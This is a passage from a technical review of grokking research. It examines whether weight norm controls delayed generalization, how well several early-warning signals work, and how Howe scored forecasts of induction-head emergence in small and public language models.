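The March preprint may contain a similar mistake. None of ten networks grokked within 15,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.01, which the preprint attributes to the lack of a gap between V_mem and V_post. But the V_post it reports for these runs is the squared norm when training stopped, and weight decay that weak shrinks V by only about a quarter in 15,000 steps. Under the delay law, even a ratio of 7.5 would take about 100,000 steps, so these networks may just have been slow.

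### Alternative explanations for the clamp results

Rescaling the weights after every step could itself disrupt learning. The team checked this with the runs at ρ = 1.00, which had the same rescaling but kept the usual norm. Those networks took about as long to generalize as networks trained without rescaling.

Rescaling the norm once had little effect. When the team changed it to between 0.70 and 1.30 times its usual value and then let training continue normally, the median time stayed within about 15% of that of unaltered runs. Training soon brought the norm back to where it would have been. Holding the norm at a set multiple throughout training, by contrast, changed the time more than sevenfold across the narrower range from 0.90 to 1.15. A researcher who tested only one brief change could therefore wrongly conclude that the norm has no influence.

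Another candidate is the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights it changes. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, argue that this ratio drives the transition and that raising it speeds up the learning of useful features. Clamping the weight norm doesn't fully separate its effect from that of the effective learning rate, because the same update is relatively smaller when the weights are larger.

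The table still shows that the effective learning rate can't fully explain the delay. Networks with a learning rate of 0.008 and the highest norm took 16,893 steps, while those with a learning rate of 0.001 and the lowest norm took 1,492. The slower group's learning rate was eight times higher and its norm only about 1.5 times higher, so its effective learning rate was also higher. The effective learning rate does matter, though, since raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm.

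The speedup below the usual norm may not be a separate effect, because networks with stronger weight decay reached the same combinations of low norm and short delay, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. They claim that the long delays above the usual norm are different because no weight decay setting can reproduce them, but they tried only settings of 1 and above in that comparison. Elsewhere they report that networks with a weight decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, almost the same as the 62.8 of networks clamped at ρ = 1.15. It is still unclear whether weak weight decay would also reproduce the delay.

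### Grokking while the norm rises

Several groups have found grokking without a falling norm. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks trained on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay grokked even though their norm rose throughout training. Kumar and colleagues saw the same in a network trained on addition modulo 23. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks*, also found it on movie reviews and images of digits, in some cases at norms outside the range expected from *Omnigrok*. Golechha concludes that the norm is correlated with grokking but doesn't cause it.

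These results are compatible with the clamp experiment, in which a high norm delayed generalization without preventing it. The March preprint also has a theorem that the norm must be lower after grokking than at memorization, but the theorem applies only to training with weight decay and assumes that the norm determines when generalization occurs.

Weight decay is also only one way of favoring simple solutions. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) reports grokking under training rules that favor other properties, such as having many weights equal to zero. The weight norm often grew while those networks generalized, so an alarm based on a falling norm would have been misleading. Weight norm also failed as an alarm in a scored test where the researcher altered the training.

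Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, explain the role of weight decay differently. After fitting its training data, a network can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up its outputs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the loss eventually rounds to zero, the gradient vanishes and learning stops. When the team changed the calculation to avoid this rounding, networks grokked without weight decay. On this account, weight decay can help by keeping the outputs small enough for learning to continue, and rounding may be what stalls some networks that appear to be held back by a large norm.

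In response to critics, Truong and colleagues argue that the norm controls timing only where it sets the scale of the network's output. Many transformers contain LayerNorm, an operation that rescales internal values to a standard size. If the weights before a LayerNorm step double, the step largely cancels the change, so the total norm can drift without affecting what the network computes.

They tested this on a one-layer attention model. With LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking varied by 15% to 17% across training sets of different sizes, while the norm of the final output weights, which come after the last LayerNorm, varied by only 3% to 5%. Holding any one group of weights at a higher norm at most roughly doubled the delay. Without LayerNorm, the total norm again had a large effect. The median time rose from 718 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 6,608 at 1.00 and 73,966 at 1.15. The exponent was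 about 15, twice that of the two-layer network, so using an estimate from one design to predict the delay in the other would give badly wrong results.

This is good evidence that the total norm is the wrong quantity to watch in a network with LayerNorm. It is a weaker answer to the critics, because the team did not repeat the critics' experiments with and without LayerNorm. It also doesn't apply to the training rules that Notsawo and colleagues studied, which can produce grokking by favoring properties other than a small norm.

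### Two results on sparse parity

The two preprints by Truong and colleagues differ on whether networks grok on sparse parity. In March, the team trained 15 networks on inputs of 20, 30 or 40 bits with three relevant positions. None of them grokked, because they learned the training examples and the general rule at about the same time. The squared weight norm at the end of training was 1.6 to 2 times its value at memorization. The team counts this as a successful prediction because, under their theory, a delay occurs only if the norm falls.

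In the June experiments, networks did grok on sparse parity. As in modular addition, the norm at grokking depended on weight decay and hardly on the learning rate. Over a fourfold range of learning rates, the norm changed by about 3%, while the time to grokking changed about fourfold. Unlike in modular addition, the norm also shifted with the amount of training data. Clamping the norm at a high value gave the same combinations of norm and delay as weakening the weight decay, so Truong and colleagues found no separate delay due to the clamp. They suggest that sparse parity has many good solutions with different norms, whereas modular addition has nearly one, but did not test this.

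The results may be compatible. Barak and colleagues found that a network learning sparse parity groks only when it has a limited number of examples, and the March preprint describes its training data as abundant. The absence of grokking in the preprint is therefore probably due to the amount of data rather than a property of the task. The rise in the norm was also not a forecast in the sense used here, because the team could detect it only by comparing the norm at memorization with the norm at the end of training.

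## Warning signals recorded during training

The weight norm is easy to measure but is an unreliable warning of grokking. Restricted and excluded loss depend on frequencies that researchers identify from the finished network. Several researchers have looked for signals that are more informative than the weight norm and that anyone can compute during training without knowing the finished circuit.

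### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues made an early proposal in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023). To find the settings that lead to grokking without training every network to the end, they looked for a sign of it in the first 400 steps of the training loss. They filtered out the slow trend of the loss curve and computed the energy of what remained, which is large when the loss oscillates strongly.

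The team trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and on S5, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The early energy and the test accuracy at step 10,000 formed similar patterns across these combinations. In one successful run, test accuracy reached 100% around step 7,000, so a reliable signal at step 400 would have given about 6,600 steps of warning.

Many of these networks did not generalize, so the comparison is more informative than one restricted to successes. But the team judged the similarity from plots and gave no alarm threshold or error rate. They also left open whether more oscillation makes generalization more or less likely. Some of the networks that failed may have just needed more training, since smaller learning rates require more steps and the limit was 10,000.

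The settings could explain the similarity. Take a single weight w with the loss ½hw², where h is the curvature. A step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If ηh is above 2, the weight overshoots the minimum and lands farther away than it started, so the loss rises. The learning rate affects both how much the loss oscillates and whether a network generalizes within 10,000 steps, so the energy may only reflect settings that the experimenter already knows. Comparing runs that differ only in seed could show whether the energy adds information, but the team did not report such a comparison.

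### Information that neurons carry jointly

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for a signal in how neurons share information. Neurons are redundant if they carry the same information and synergistic if they carry information together that none of them carries alone. The team measured the balance with a quantity called O-information:

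Ω = (n − 2) · H(all) + the sum over every j of [H(j) − H(all except j)],

where n is the number of variables and H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record something. Three copies of one random bit have Ω = 1 + 3 · (1 − 1) = 1. Two random bits and their parity have Ω = 2 + 3 · (1 − 2) = −1, because any two of them look unrelated but together they determine the third. Positive values indicate redundancy and negative values synergy.

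The researchers trained a small network with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, using five seeds for each setting. They sorted the neurons into ten groups and searched all combinations of two or more groups for the strongest synergy. In the three settings that grokked, synergy peaked early in training. In four settings that never grokked, it stayed lower or dropped quickly without recovering.

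Two of those four settings make the test too easy, because you can predict that the networks will fail without an internal signal. These settings used weight decays of 10 and 50 with a learning rate of 0.03. In the standard form of their training rule, a weight decay of 10 removes 30% of every weight at each step, and a weight decay of 50 multiplies every weight by −0.5. Networks trained this way can hardly retain anything.

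Clauw and colleagues don't give a lead time, and an observer can recognize a peak only after the curve has started to fall. They present the result as a hypothesis that needs to be checked with more models and statistical tests. The calculation's main advantage is that it requires no knowledge of the task, but they acknowledge that it is hard to scale to larger networks.

### Swapping the order of two training steps

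The most extensive claims concern the commutator defect, which Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, first measured on modular arithmetic. The calculation takes a copy of the network and two batches of training examples, A and B. It makes one gradient step on A and then one on B, returns to the original weights, and makes the steps in the opposite order. If the first step doesn't change the gradient for the second, both orders end at the same weights. If the loss surface is curved, they usually don't. The defect is

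D = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|ηg_A| · |ηg_B|),

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of final weights and ηg_A and ηg_B are the sizes of the individual steps.

Xu interprets a rising defect as growing curvature, but the defect D also depends on the size of the gradients. Suppose both gradients have size 1 and D is 5. If the gradients shrink to 0.05 while the curvature stays the same, the distance between the end points falls by a factor of 20 but the denominator falls by a factor of 400, so D rises to 100. In real networks the curvature changes too, so finding the cause of a rise requires separate measurements.

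A second paper, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), tested the signal on two other tasks, SCAN and Dyck. SCAN requires a network to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and Dyck requires it to track how deeply parentheses are nested. A warning is recorded when the defect first exceeds both 20 and ten times its early level. Xu had set this rule in the arithmetic work and kept it for the new tasks, which is better than choosing a new threshold for each.

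On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm went off before the jump in 11 of them and never went off in the other. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked, and the paper's list of individual runs shows an early alarm in all 15. The alarm preceded the jump by 800 to 112,000 steps on SCAN, 200 to 65,000 on Dyck, and 600 to 1,600 on modular arithmetic at the main learning rate.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as the jump. Xu measures the lead times for SCAN and Dyck up to the point where test accuracy has stayed at 98% or more for three measurements. By that definition, the average lead in three Dyck runs is about 4,700 steps. Elsewhere in the same paper, Xu uses the first time accuracy reaches 95%, which cuts the average lead in those runs to 800 steps. For most of the longer lead, the network was already giving mostly correct answers.

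### The lead-time law

Xu fitted a power law to the SCAN runs, with lead time Δt and grokking time t:

Δt = 0.149 · t^1.18.

The line appears to fit very well, explaining 99% of the variation on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.990). The exponents for Dyck and modular arithmetic were 1.13 and 1.27. Because all three exponents are above 1, Xu concludes that the warning takes up a larger share of the run as training gets slower, which would make the signal most useful when the wait is longest.

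If a warning signal always appears early in training, its lead time over generalization is nearly the length of the run, as it would be for an alarm set off at step 0. The lead time will therefore correlate with run length whatever the signal measures.

If an alarm went off at step 1,000 in every run, a network that grokked at step 2,000 would get 1,000 steps of warning, and one that grokked at step 4,000 would get 3,000. Doubling the grokking time triples the lead time in this example, so a power law fitted to lead time against grokking time would have an exponent above 1. For Xu's 11 SCAN runs, such an alarm gives an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of about 0.986. These are almost the same as the published values, although the alarm uses no information about the network.

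The law also fails for slow runs, where it is supposed to be most useful. Beyond about 39,000 steps, it gives a lead longer than the run itself. Xu's slowest SCAN run grokked at step 115,000. The formula gives that run a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the warning about 25,000 steps before training began. The actual warning came at step 3,000. The Dyck formula, 0.239 · t^1.132, has the same problem beyond about 51,000 steps, and the slowest Dyck run took 68,000. A power law with an exponent above 1 can fit a limited range of times, but it can't hold indefinitely, because a lead can't be longer than the run.

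To forecast a jump, an observer would have to solve for the unknown grokking time from the onset. For an onset at step 1,500, the SCAN formula gives two possible grokking times, near steps 4,700 and 29,000. It has no solution for onsets later than about step 2,400, including that of the slowest run.

The individual runs show how little the onset reveals about the date.

| Task and learning rate | Onset at step | Jump at step |
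|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |

Two SCAN runs with the same settings had the same onset, but one took four times as long as the other to grok. In the last three Dyck runs, the earliest alarm came before the latest jump. At best, an early onset indicates that a jump may come later, but not how long to wait for it or when to stop training.

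The exponent also depended on which runs were included. Xu reports that an earlier Dyck analysis with three learning rates gave an exponent of about 0.91, and that adding three more learning rates raised it above 1.

### Intervening on the updates

The interventions are better evidence that the defect is connected to grokking. Xu first found the few directions in which the weights moved most during an ordinary run. Xu then started new runs from the same weights, with changes intended to raise the defect or suppress movement outside those directions.

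| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large push that raises the defect | no effect | did not grok | 50% faster |
| Repeated small noise | no effect | 32% faster | 40% faster |
| Remove movement outside the main directions | did not grok | 2.3 times slower | 50% slower |
| Penalize movement outside the main directions | did not grok | did not grok | delayed |

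Suppressing movement outside the main directions delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, and stronger suppression had a larger effect. These results are much harder to attribute to coincidence than an early onset is. Xu concludes that this movement is necessary for grokking.

That conclusion is plausible but not very specific. The arithmetic networks had at most 24 main directions, out of about 290,000 possible ones. Confining updates to so few directions would probably slow many kinds of learning, whatever happened to the defect.

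A speedup is stronger evidence, because crude interference is less likely to help a network. On Dyck, the network that received one large push grokked after about 1,500 steps, while ordinary runs at that learning rate took between 2,900 and 7,500. The SCAN result is weaker. Runs with added noise took about 8,500 steps, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 for ordinary runs in that experiment, but ordinary runs at the same learning rate in the main SCAN experiment took only 6,500 to 7,200. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It also describes the 32% speedup as relative to the fastest ordinary run, but 8,500 is only about 11% below 9,500.

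On modular arithmetic, raising the defect had no effect, although it should have made the jump come earlier if the defect controlled the timing. The interventions therefore support a causal role, on at least some tasks, for the kind of movement that accompanies the defect, but they don't show that the defect's onset can predict exactly when the jump will happen.

The timing of other geometric signals in the same work, relative to grokking, varied by task. The weights' movement at first becomes more concentrated in a single direction. On Dyck and modular arithmetic, this concentration began to fall before the network grokked, but on SCAN it was still rising afterward. An alarm calibrated on the first two tasks would therefore have missed the jump on SCAN.

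### Clusters in the last layer

In *ILDR* (short for inter/intra-class distance ratio), Golwala (2026) looked for a signal in the network's internal representations. Just before its output layer, the network represents each input as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Golwala grouped the inputs by their correct answer, found the center of each group, and divided the average squared distance between centers by the average squared distance of the points from their own center. If the centers are 2 apart and each point is 1 from its own center, the ratio is 4. If the points move in to a distance of 0.5, the ratio rises to 16.

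The calculation uses only examples kept out of training, so memorized answers can't raise the ratio. The alarm triggers when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold using a single seed and then kept it fixed.

The main test used eight seeds of a one-layer transformer learning multiplication modulo 97. In every run, the alarm came before the model reached 95% test accuracy, with a lead of 500 to 1,300 steps (950 on average). An alarm based on the weight norm came an average of 450 steps after grokking.

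Unlike the onsets in the Dyck runs, these alarms contained some information about timing. Networks with later alarms tended to grok later. Adding 950 steps to each alarm gives the jump with an average error of about 210 steps, compared with 350 for guessing the average grokking time of step 5,100 for every run. Both figures flatter the rules, because the offset and the average come from the same eight runs. In a separate experiment with five runs, the same two rules give average errors of 490 and 520 steps, so the advantage almost disappears. (The description of that experiment doesn't specify its task, which may have been different.)

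The alarm can also come late. In those five runs, Golwala measured test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm and found 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%. Random guessing would give about 1%, so in most of the runs the visible rise was well under way by then. Computing ILDR requires labeled examples outside the training set, which can also be used to measure test accuracy directly. The natural comparison is an alarm triggered when test accuracy first exceeds, say, 5%, but the paper doesn't include one.

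The alarm gave longer leads in slower runs. On S5, the ILDR alarm sounded at step 5,400 and the network grokked at step 20,200. But the weight-norm alarm also sounded early, at step 7,600, so much of the long lead came from the length of the run. With 40% of the table used for training, the network grokked at step 3,000 and the ILDR alarm sounded 500 steps later. Golwala attributes the missing lead to representations and accuracy improving together, but the rule takes its baseline at step 3,000, so the alarm couldn't have sounded any earlier. Each of these other settings had only one run.

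Golwala also cut the weight decay to a tenth of its value when the alarm went off, which delayed grokking from an average of about 5,600 steps to 16,300. This shows that weight decay still mattered at that point, as expected from the delay experiments. It doesn't show that the timing of the alarm was special, because no comparison runs received the same change earlier or later.

### Runs that never generalize

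The published experiments reveal less about how often these alarms sound on runs that fail.

| Signal | Reported lead time | Evidence from runs that did not generalize |
|---|---|---|
| Early loss oscillations | none; measured in the first 400 steps | many runs, but with different settings |
| Synergy peak | none | four settings, two with extreme weight decay |
| Commutator defect, modular arithmetic | 600–1,600 steps at the main learning rate | defect also rose 30- to 50-fold in runs that failed |
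| Commutator defect, SCAN and Dyck | 200–112,000 steps | six controls without weight decay |
| ILDR | 500–1,300 steps in the main test | no unaltered run that failed |

The arithmetic result is the strongest evidence against the commutator defect as a warning signal. Networks trained on a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab modulo 97 never grokked, though their defect rose 30- to 50-fold. The alarm requires only a tenfold increase, so these runs would probably have triggered it, provided the defect also passed 20. Xu therefore describes the onset as necessary but not sufficient for grokking. The SCAN network that grokked without an onset suggests that, with this threshold, it isn't strictly necessary either.

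Xu reports no false positives for SCAN and Dyck because none of the six controls grokked. But a false positive is an alarm on a run that doesn't grok, so it matters whether the alarm sounded on those controls. The best candidates for a fair test are the one SCAN run and the one Dyck run that failed to grok with the same weight decay as the successful runs, and the lists of individual onsets omit both.

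Another weakness of the controls is that they all had a weight decay of 0, while every SCAN and Dyck run that grokked had a weight decay of 1. Any quantity that responds to weight decay would separate the two groups, even if it had nothing to do with generalization.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, argue that many existing measures can improve even when the network doesn't generalize. In their analysis of a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, weight decay spaces the representations of the numbers evenly, and various progress measures indirectly track this evenness. Even spacing isn't enough for generalization, because the choice of training examples also limits the test accuracy the network can reach. If most test pairs have no training pairs nearby, a measure of evenness could improve as it does in a successful run while test accuracy stays low.

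An account based on weight decay can't cover every case, since some networks grok without it. But it suggests a way to test whether a warning signal tracks generalization or only weight decay. Researchers can keep the weight decay the same and vary the training pairs, so that some networks can generalize and others can't. The signal should differ between the two groups if it tracks generalization, and look much the same if it tracks only weight decay.

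It is not yet clear whether signals borrowed from physics can warn of sudden generalization. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived spectral indicators, including one modeled on heat capacity, and applied them to four kinds of sudden change in training. According to Howe, they report no lead times or false-alarm rates. Howe's own spectral probe, which also needed no labeled examples, initially seemed to give a lead of 34,200 steps. But it raised false alarms on new runs, and Howe found that it mostly detected whether the training had been altered.

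## Forecasts fixed in advance and scored

Xu and Golwala both fixed an alarm threshold before their main tests, but neither measured how often the alarm sounds on comparable runs that fail. Howe's preprint, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, is the most direct attempt to measure this, and covers 466 grokking runs and 118 small language models. No alarm had a low enough false-alarm rate to pass on the arithmetic tasks used to study grokking, but in the language models one alarm predicted the timing of a particular ability quite precisely.

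### The rules of the test

A forecast needs a definition of the event it predicts. In the addition experiments described earlier, Howe counted a network as having generalized at the first of three consecutive measurements with a test accuracy of at least 95%. For the forecasting work, Howe also tried placing the event where a score reached half its highest value. This rule failed twice because of outliers, so Howe switched to fixed levels. The earlier rule also couldn't be applied until a run ended, because the highest value wasn't known before then, and it could mark an event in a run that never acquired the capability.

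Each forecaster gets one alarm per run. Otherwise, it could keep sounding alarms until one happened to fall shortly before the jump. A forecaster may raise a false alarm on at most 5% of negative runs. Howe started requiring a minimum number of negative runs after fitting an alarm with only one, which produced a meaningless threshold because the false-alarm rate could only be 0% or 100%. With the minimum of five, one false alarm makes the rate 20%, so the 5% cap allows none until there are at least 20 negative runs.

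An alarm alone doesn't predict the step at which the event will occur, so Howe also used prediction intervals. A prediction interval is a range of steps that should contain the event with a stated probability, and its coverage is the share of events that fall inside. Howe built the intervals with conformal prediction, which uses the errors in earlier runs instead of assuming how errors are distributed. Suppose that in 19 earlier runs, the shortest gap between the alarm and the event was 800 steps and the longest was 1,200. If the next run is of the same kind, its gap is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to last among the 20, so it has an 18 in 20 chance (90%) of falling between the shortest and longest earlier gaps. An alarm at step 5,000 then gives an interval from step 5,800 to 6,200. The guarantee no longer holds if the training settings change, because the new run is then of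 a different kind.

Howe committed the forecasting rules to a public code repository before starting the runs that tested them. The commitments included "kill criteria", results that would count as the failure of a claim. Four of these results occurred, three in the grokking experiments.

### An alarm that worked until the training changed

Under familiar training conditions, the grokking forecasts came a median of 10,400 steps before generalization, about half the time an ordinary run in Howe's addition experiments typically took to generalize. But when Howe intervened in the training, the weight-norm alarm's lead time fell to zero.

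An experiment in Howe's first preprint on structural hints helps explain this. The extra loss term that grouped number pairs by their correct sum had also increased the weight norm. To test whether the norm was responsible for the results, Howe recorded it throughout these runs, then trained networks without the extra term, rescaling their weights at every step to match the recorded norm. Each of these networks had the same starting weights and training pairs as the original run it was matched to. None of the 15 generalized, including one matched to a run that had generalized by step 9,800.

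The weight norm is the same in the original and the copy, so an alarm based only on it must go off for both or for neither. Whatever the threshold, it will either give a false alarm on the copy or miss the original.

The same norm can also correspond to very different waiting times. In the companion preprint, Howe held the norm at various values between 35 and 70, with and without the correct groups, using three networks per setting. Raising the norm by 10 made generalization at least about 31 times slower in ordinary training, but only 1.22 times slower with the correct groups. The first figure is a lower bound because none of the ordinary networks at high norms generalized in time. Still, the difference is large enough to show that a norm threshold fitted to one kind of training can be badly wrong for another.

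Thresholds fitted in one domain also failed to transfer to another, which met a second kill criterion. The third criterion concerned the spectral probe mentioned earlier, which had appeared to give long advance warning only because it was detecting the intervention.

### Why the arithmetic alarms failed the 5% cap

No forecaster met the 5% cap on the algorithmic tasks. Howe attributes this to some of the negative runs, which gave a stronger signal than the runs that later generalized. These were "trap" runs, in which a network develops the structure an alarm is meant to detect but doesn't acquire the capability.

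To see why this is so damaging, suppose that 20 runs grok and 20 don't, and that an alarm sounds when some measure of internal structure crosses a threshold.

| Threshold (invented) | False alarms in 20 negative runs | Timely alarms in 20 grokking runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 |

Only the highest threshold meets the cap on false alarms, and it catches two of the 20 jumps. The measure is informative, since at every threshold the alarm goes off more often on runs that grok than on runs that don't. But whether a threshold meets the cap depends on the few negative runs that score highest. If those networks have as much structure as one about to generalize, any threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes most of the runs that grok.

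This failure is compatible with the first hint preprint, in which Howe reported that internal structure preceded and predicted generalization in all 95 runs, because "preceded" and "predicted" rest on different thresholds. Structure preceded generalization in that every network that generalized had first met the loose criterion described earlier. It predicted generalization in that every network with more than 80% of its embedding strength in eight frequencies generalized.

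A forecaster must apply one threshold to every run. The loose criterion also gives a false alarm on a run that stalled. An 80% threshold gives no false alarms in this set, but its warning may come too late to be useful, since Howe describes accuracy as jumping while these measures finish rising. The claim that structure comes first also holds automatically for the 44 runs that never generalized. The earlier result therefore supports the view that structure is part of how the networks generalize, but it did not test whether structure can be used as an alarm.

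The stalled runs also make the failure harder to interpret, because they count as negative even if their accuracy was still climbing at the step limit. If runs like these were among the traps, some of the false alarms were wrong only about whether the network would finish in time. That is still an error for someone deciding when to stop training, but a less serious one than an alarm on a network that is learning nothing.

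The closest independent test had a similar problem. Even at its higher threshold, the alarm in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* had a false-alarm rate of 25%, against a cap of 5%. Its lead times may also be overstated, because the paper measures them up to the first step with 99% test accuracy, and accuracy may have started rising some time before that.

According to Howe, these results show a tradeoff between keeping false alarms rare and staying reliable when training changes. Fitting an alarm closely to runs that have already failed can make it stricter, but those runs show only the ways of failing that someone has tried. Howe therefore advises retesting every alarm after a change in training, even if an earlier version passed.

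### A circuit that forms before another

The language-model experiments used induction, the capability of continuing a sequence that has appeared before. Induction has a known precursor, a circuit that forms first and that the later circuit depends on. Suppose a text mentions Vella Okoro, and the name Vella comes up again several pages later. An induction head attends to the word that followed the earlier Vella and makes Okoro the likely next word. This works even for names that the model never saw in training.

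To find Okoro, the induction head needs information about the word before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each token (a word or piece of a word) to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The position of Okoro then holds the information that Vella came before it, and the induction head attends to Okoro by matching on that information.

Barez and colleagues describe experimental evidence that the induction circuit depends on the previous-token head and doesn't just happen to form after it. When researchers built the previous-token step directly into a model's attention calculation, the induction circuit could form within a single layer instead of two.

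A previous-token head is also easier to watch for than the key frequencies in modular addition. It can appear in a different place in every model, but an observer can find it during training by checking whether any head attends mostly to the preceding token. Researchers had to analyze trained models to discover the circuit, but they don't need to repeat that analysis for each new run.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings and different seeds. Ranking the runs by when their previous-token heads formed gave almost the same order as ranking them by when their induction heads formed, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. For 30 runs, 0.977 means that a typical run's positions in the two rankings differ by about two places.

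The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of training. The most favorable alarm based on the loss ranked the runs equally well, but its lead was only 50 steps, which means it detects the jump as it begins. Howe originally registered rank correlation alone as the measure of success, and by that standard the two alarms would have tied. This mistake led to the rule that ranking and lead time must be reported together.

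The seeds differed little in their timing, and the spread between them exceeded the minimum Howe had set by only 0.01. When runs finish at similar times, an interval can contain nearly all the events even if the alarm doesn't help much, because guessing the average would also come close. The ranking is better evidence here, since the average does not distinguish early runs from late ones.

### Tests on runs that didn't exist yet

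Howe first made forecasts by adding a fixed gap, based on the 975-step median, to the time of the alarm. The forecast intervals contained the event in all 15 runs held back from fitting. Howe then froze the rule and started new runs with two training configurations that had not been used to develop it.

A later rule, which used a multiple of the alarm time instead of the fixed gap, had a separate blind test. The last column gives the lowest true coverage reasonably compatible with each result (a one-sided 95% confidence bound).

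| Test | Events inside the interval | True coverage could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds, same configuration | 15 of 15 | 82% |
| First new configuration | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| Second new configuration | 9 of 10 | 61% |
| New learning rate, later rule | 5 of 5 | 55% |

Across all the tests, 39 of 40 events fell inside their intervals. That is a very good record, and 24 of those successes were in runs that Howe started after fixing the rule. But the individual tests are small, and a method that is right 55% of the time would pass the last one about once in 20 attempts.

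### Languages designed to fool the alarm

Counting false alarms requires runs in which the capability can't appear. If every seed eventually learns, these runs don't arise naturally, so Howe deliberately blocked induction. One way to do this is to remove the training signal the capability depends on. For induction, that signal is repetition, since a model gains nothing from learning to continue repeated sequences if its training text has none. Another way is to change the model's design so that the circuit can't form.

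In the original language, the precursor was a good warning sign of induction because it was useful for little else. Howe then designed a second language in which knowing the previous token directly helps to predict the next one, so training builds previous-token heads whether or not induction follows. Designing it took several attempts. One version was unlearnable and offered no benefit from forming the precursor, and another was so rich that induction didn't appear before the step limit.

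In the version that worked, the previous-token alarm went off in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked induction. An observer who had seen only the first language would have had good reason to trust it. The failure resembles the one in the arithmetic tasks because in both, training rewarded a structure that normally precedes the capability but did not produce the capability.

The repaired alarm sounds only if the previous-token head has formed and the model's behavior already shows a graded sign of the capability at the same measurement. Howe reports that either signal alone gives false alarms under some conditions. The combination gave none on 33 blocked runs across both languages, and in the second language it perfectly ranked the runs that acquired induction.

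The repaired alarm can go off only after the model's behavior shows some trace of induction, whereas the original measured a circuit that could exist before any trace appeared. The new alarm is therefore closer to ordinary testing, and it can help only if the trace grows gradually enough to leave some lead time. Someone must also know which behavior to measure. Howe devised the combination after the simpler alarm had failed, so the next unfamiliar language might expose another weakness.

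### From a fixed gap to a proportional one

The fixed gap passed its tests on two new configurations partly by luck, since Howe later found that neither change had much effect on the overall pace of training. Halving the learning rate multiplied the time between alarm and event by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. Howe had hoped to find a single setting that controlled the gap. Because both settings did, the result met the fourth kill criterion.

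The proportion was much more stable than the gap. Across 80 runs, with both languages and several settings, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the event. The middle half of the runs fell between 82.5% and 86.5%, and the full range was 73.9% to 89.8%. Dividing 1 by 0.843 gives the new rule:

event time ≈ 1.19 × alarm time.

Suppose an alarm comes at step 5,225 and the event at step 6,200. If a lower learning rate makes everything 2.27 times slower, the alarm comes at about step 11,860 and the event at about step 14,070. The fixed rule, which adds the original gap of 975 steps to the alarm step, would predict the event at step 12,835, more than 1,200 steps too early. Multiplying the alarm step by 1.19 instead gives step 14,113, only about 40 steps too late.

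For its interval, the rule uses multipliers from 1.11 to 1.36. These are roughly the extremes observed in the 80 runs. An alarm at step 5,500 then gives

1.11 × 5,500 = 6,105 and 1.36 × 5,500 = 7,480,

so the event should come between those steps, with a central estimate of about 6,545. The observer would have at least 605 steps of warning and at most 1,980.

The interval narrows the possibilities substantially, since its ends differ by a factor of only 1.23, while the time to the event varied by a factor of three across the 80 runs. It is also more precise than a forecast based on the commutator defect would have been. In Xu's SCAN runs, the jump came between 1.8 and nearly 11 times as late as the onset, so multiplying the onset time by a constant would not have given a useful prediction.

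Howe derived the proportion from finished runs, then fixed the interval and tested it at a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used. All five events fell inside the interval, and there were no false alarms on new blocked runs. The small errors are more impressive than the count. The actual multipliers ranged from 1.160 to 1.226, so the central estimate was within about 3% of the correct time in every case.

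Nobody has explained why the warning covers about the last sixth of training before the capability appears. Howe hypothesizes that different structures compete for the same training signal, which would delay the precursor and the capability in similar proportions. Without an explanation, researchers cannot predict which changes to the model or the task would alter that fraction.

### Public language models

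Howe also looked for the precursor in Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2, three families of openly released language models with saved copies from different points in training. The previous-token head formed before induction in all three. After a billion tokens of training, OLMo-2 had the precursor but not yet induction, which is the situation in which a forecast would be useful.

These models confirm the order of events but hardly test the timing rule, because the public copies were often saved too far apart in training to separate the alarm from the event at a multiplier of 1.19. Howe's registered predictions for Pythia were wrong on both counts, because the precursor formed earlier than expected and the loss predicted induction better than expected. The smallest Pythia model later lost some of its induction ability, so correctly forecasting when an ability appears doesn't guarantee that it will last.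 The preprint lists seven sets of models in its abstract but five in its list of data.

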